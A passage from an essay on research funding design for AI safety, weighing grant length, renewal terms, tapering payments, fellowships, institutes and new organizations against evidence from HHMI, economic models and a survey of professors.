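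HHMI's support raised the number of papers by 39%, the number in the most-cited 1% by 96%, and the number of flops by 35%. A flop is a paper that did worse than anything the scientist had published before the appointment. If HHMI had only picked people who were about to succeed anyway, flops should have become rarer. The economists read the increase as a sign that the scientists were taking more risks. But flops grew no faster than total output, so on these figures an HHMI paper was about as likely to flop as a comparable scientist's and about 40% more likely to be in the most-cited 1%.

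This result is impressive, but it reflects more than grant length. HHMI also gave researchers more money, freedom and prestige, and the study can't separate the effects of these from the effect of longer funding. The weighting also can't correct for promise that HHMI's judges saw but that didn't appear in the publication record.

### Why a funder might tolerate early failure

Azoulay and two colleagues took their theory partly from a separate model by one of them, Gustavo Manso. In that model, a worker chooses between a familiar method and a new one that will probably fail but would be worth reusing if it worked.

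Suppose our programmer has a year, divided into two halves. The familiar method gives a useful result half the time. The new method has a 40% chance of working, and if it works once it will always work. Using the familiar method all year produces 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 useful result on average. Trying the new method first, and going back to the familiar one if it fails, produces

0.4 + (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 1.1.

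The funder should want the programmer to try the new method. But if the funder renews a six-month grant only after a useful result, a programmer with rent to pay will choose the familiar method, because it gives a 50% chance of renewal and the new one only 40%.

A one-year grant removes this penalty, but it doesn't give the programmer a reason to explore, or even to work hard. Manso proposes tolerating early failure and rewarding later success. A programmer who tried the new method first has a 70% chance of a useful result in the second half, compared with 50% for one who didn't, so exploring is the better choice if the next grant depends on the second half. In some versions of the model, the best contract even rewards early failure. Azoulay told MIT News that a researcher has to believe that "short-term failure will not be punished."

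Florian Ederer and Manso later tested the idea with volunteers who ran a simulated lemonade stand for twenty rounds. Players whose pay depended only on the later rounds explored more, and were more likely to find the best strategy, than players who received a fixed wage or a share of every round's profit. Players explored less when they could be dismissed halfway through, but a payment on dismissal reduced this effect. Most research, unlike the game, has no best strategy that can be found within an hour, but the threat of dismissal closely resembles the risk that a six-month grant won't be renewed.

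### What professors would give up for an extra year

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Kyle Myers and Wei Yang Tham tried to separate a grant's length from its other features. Between October 2022 and March 2023, they surveyed 4,175 professors at about 150 American universities. They asked each professor to imagine a grant of $100,000 to $2 million lasting two to ten years, with the amount and length chosen at random. The professor then picked the two most important changes the grant would allow from a list of five. The list included working faster, taking more risks and making results more reliable.

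Doubling the length made professors about 4 percentage points less likely to choose speed. It had no clear effect on reliability, or on risk-taking across the whole sample. But the effect on risk-taking was about 7 points larger for tenured professors, whose jobs are permanent, than for the rest. Long funding may therefore encourage risks mainly among people who would keep their jobs if the risks went badly.

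The survey asked about hypothetical grants, and only 3.3% of the people contacted completed it, though they resembled the others in funding and publications. Realistic changes to a grant, of 15% to 30%, shifted the answers by only 1 or 2 points. Myers and Tham concluded that the terms of a grant probably matter more for who applies than for how recipients work. This is consistent with the worry that short grants keep good people from applying for AI safety funding.

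In a second exercise, professors saw a shorter grant of a stated size and named the size at which a longer one would be just as attractive. If the shorter grant is worth *A*₁ over *D*₁ years and the longer one lasts *D*₂ years, the matching amount is

*A*₂ = *A*₁ × (*D*₁/*D*₂)^((1 − γ)/γ),

where γ measures how much money matters relative to time. A γ of 1 would mean that extra time was worth nothing. The estimate was 0.77, which makes the exponent about 0.3. The average shorter grant was $782,000 over 3.5 years, so for a 4.5-year grant

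*A*₂ = $782,000 × (3.5/4.5)^0.304 ≈ $725,000.

The professors would have given up about $57,000, or 7% of the grant, for the extra year. Leaving out the tenth of professors most willing to trade money for time reduces the figure to about $34,000.

This price can't apply to an independent researcher who lives on the grant, because a longer grant is useful to them only if it is also larger. If our programmer has $30,000 for six months, the formula implies that $24,300 for a year would be just as good. At $5,000 a month, that money would last less than five months. The professors in the survey earned about $157,000 a year on average, and only $25,000 of it came from grants and similar sources, so they could spread the same research money over more years and still cover their living costs.

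### From professors to independent researchers

The median grant at the universities in the survey was $300,000 over three years. HHMI's advantage was over NIH grants that already lasted three to five years, and the shortest hypothetical grant lasted two. None of these studies compares six months with two years, the choice an AI safety funder is more likely to face. The effect could be larger for such short grants, because researchers fear losing their income more when the end is only months away. It could also be smaller, because a two-year grant doesn't give an independent researcher anything like tenure.

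HHMI also chose scientists who already had laboratories, salaries and excellent records, whereas many independent AI safety researchers are trying research for the first time, so funders start them on short trials. The HHMI results are therefore a better argument for long support after a trial or two than for giving it to everyone at the start.

The speed of AI progress is a weaker objection to longer funding if the money supports a person instead of a fixed project. A three-year plan to study one model may be out of date within a year, but HHMI funded people, and its scientists could change direction. A funder could do the same by promising our programmer two years of income without requiring two years of work on the same tool. The funder would then rely on the programmer's judgment about what to drop, which is hard to assess in someone with no record.

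### Ways to pay for longer work

The simplest option is a two-year grant with a review after the first year. The second year's money is set aside from the start, and the researcher loses it only if the review goes badly. Unlike someone applying for a second one-year grant, the researcher doesn't have to compete with new applicants or worry that the fund has raised its bar. However, the funder can't use the reserved money for anyone else in the meantime. With $1.2 million, a fund paying each researcher $60,000 a year can start 20 people on one-year grants but only ten on two-year grants. If the review ends three of the ten grants, the fund can give that $180,000 to other researchers, but a year later than it otherwise could have.

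Under its *Guidelines and Policies* (2025), Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on emerging technologies, welcomed multi-year projects and could pay for longer or more expensive ones in installments as they reached agreed milestones. Grants typically ranged from $10,000 to over $300,000. The institute has since replaced that program with a call for work on particular topics, which closed on October 31, 2026, and typically offered $30,000 to $100,000. Manifund lists a joint call from Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and others for research on the safety of interacting AI systems, with awards of up to $1 million over one or two years. That call closed in August, and the funders had announced no awards by November 1.

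Automatic renewal goes further, because the funder states the conditions in advance and pays if the researcher meets them. Our programmer might get another six months for releasing a working version of the tool, finding ten outside users and continuing full-time. A researcher with a 95% chance of meeting such conditions each time has a 77% chance of completing three years on six-month grants, compared with 33% if each renewal has an 80% chance. The funder saves time on evaluation but has to keep paying when a better applicant turns up. It also has to choose conditions it can check easily, and these may reward the wrong thing. Requiring ten users, for example, doesn't suit theoretical work and may lead a programmer to build something popular instead of something important. None of the main AI safety funders seems to offer automatic renewal, though Foresight's milestones come closest.

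A cheaper option is to keep paying people for a while after their grant isn't renewed. HHMI did this generously, with two years of declining support, and an AI safety funder could do it with two months' pay. In the earlier example, a programmer on a 26-week grant had to reapply by week 10 to have eight weeks to look for a job after a rejection. Two months' pay after a rejection would cover the job search and move that deadline back to week 18. The programmer would still have to apply by week 16 to avoid a gap in pay if the fund said yes, because the money takes two weeks to arrive, but that application could include six more weeks of results than one sent in week 10. If a fund tries out ten people and turns down seven, it pays an extra 7 × $10,000 = $70,000, or 7% on top of the $1 million that the trials and renewals cost in that example.

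This seems a very good use of 7%, since it also reduces the penalty for trying something that fails. But it doesn't help anyone finish a long project, and the field's funders don't seem to offer it as a standard term.

Salaried fellowships offer more security, but to very few people. Schmidt Sciences plans to take up to three fellows in residence at its AI institute for 2027, at $160,000 each. Its priorities include alignment and interpretability, but also subjects outside safety. Each salary would pay for four $40,000 grants, so the funder has to be fairly confident in its choice. Fellowship programs can also stop from one year to the next. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, is not accepting applications for its PhD fellowship in autumn 2026 while it reassesses the program.

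A host institute can employ someone for as long as it has money and a use for their work. LawZero, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in June 2025, is building an AI system meant to monitor other AI systems and keep them within limits. It will receive C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. The money will pay for computing, an office in Berlin and more researchers. Few independent researchers could get that much computing any other way, but they would have to work on the institute's program and get hired first. Many of LawZero's researchers have connections to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio also founded. For the funder, an institute is expensive to start and hard to shrink, since cutting its budget can put many people out of work at once.

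The last option is for the researcher to start an organization. Coefficient Giving's Project Tailwind, which opened in September 2026, offers founders between $200,000 and $2 million to begin, and potentially $200 million or more for groups that grow. Halcyon Futures starts and funds new organizations, giving nonprofits up to $3 million in seed money. It says it has launched 30 organizations and companies, which have since raised $500 million. That averages nearly $17 million each, though a few large ones may account for most of it.

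These sums are much larger than an individual's grant but may not last longer. At $5,000 a month, $200,000 would support our programmer for more than three years, but it would cover two employees who each cost $8,000 a month for only about one year. The programmer would also have to hire and manage people and raise money for their salaries, which is a poor fit for someone who mainly wanted to write fewer applications. Starting an organization makes sense when the work needs several people and no existing institute wants to do it.

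| Way to fund | Researcher's security | Funder's flexibility | Work it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year grant with a review | Good for a year, fairly good for the second | Moderate: the funder can stop at the review but has to reserve the money | Uncertain research by someone with a record |
| Automatic renewal | Good if the researcher controls whether the conditions come true | Low while the researcher meets them | Software, datasets and other work with visible results |
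| Tapering final payment | Protects against a sudden stop, not against rejection | High | First attempts by new researchers |
| Salaried fellowship | Good for its term, none afterwards | Low during the term, high between terms | Individual research by experienced people |
| Host institute | As good as the institute's finances | Low | Long programs that need a team or a lot of computing |
| New organization | Poor at first, better if it raises more | High at first, lower once it has staff | Work that needs several people and has no home |

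### Long commitments and short grants

A funder that commits money for several years may still give researchers grants that last only months. In September 2026 the German technology investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years to AI safety, mostly aimed at individuals and young organizations. According to GTR Foundation's *German Tech Investor Jan Beckers Commits €50 Million to Reduce Risks* (2026), the foundation's new AI Safety Fund will offer anything from initial money for research or computing to several years' help in building an organization. The pledge comes to between €7 million and €17 million a year, depending on how quickly the fund spends it. The fund will probably still exist when an applicant's first grant ends, but applicants can't tell from the pledge how long that grant will be. The fund doesn't publish its grant sizes, and the only multi-year support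 it mentions is for organizations.

An intermediary with long-term funding may still give only short grants. In 2025, Coefficient Giving made a three-year grant of $25.6 million to BlueDot, about $8.5 million a year, which BlueDot can spend on its general work. That lets BlueDot hire staff and plan ahead, but its seed grants to new projects last only six to 12 months. Other long commitments don't cover wages, so researchers need a salary from elsewhere to benefit. According to Manifund, the chipmaker NVIDIA promised in October 2026 to provide computing worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

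A donor's long commitment makes longer grants easier to offer. Suppose a fund receives $1.2 million a year and makes two-year grants of $60,000 a year. If it can't count on next year's money, it has to hold back the second year of each grant, so it can fund only ten people. If a donor has promised the money for three years, it can fund 20 and pay for their second year out of next year's income. That would leave nothing for new applicants in the second year, so the fund might prefer to start ten people each year and let the two groups overlap. In the third year, it couldn't promise new grantees a second year out of future income until the donor renewed.
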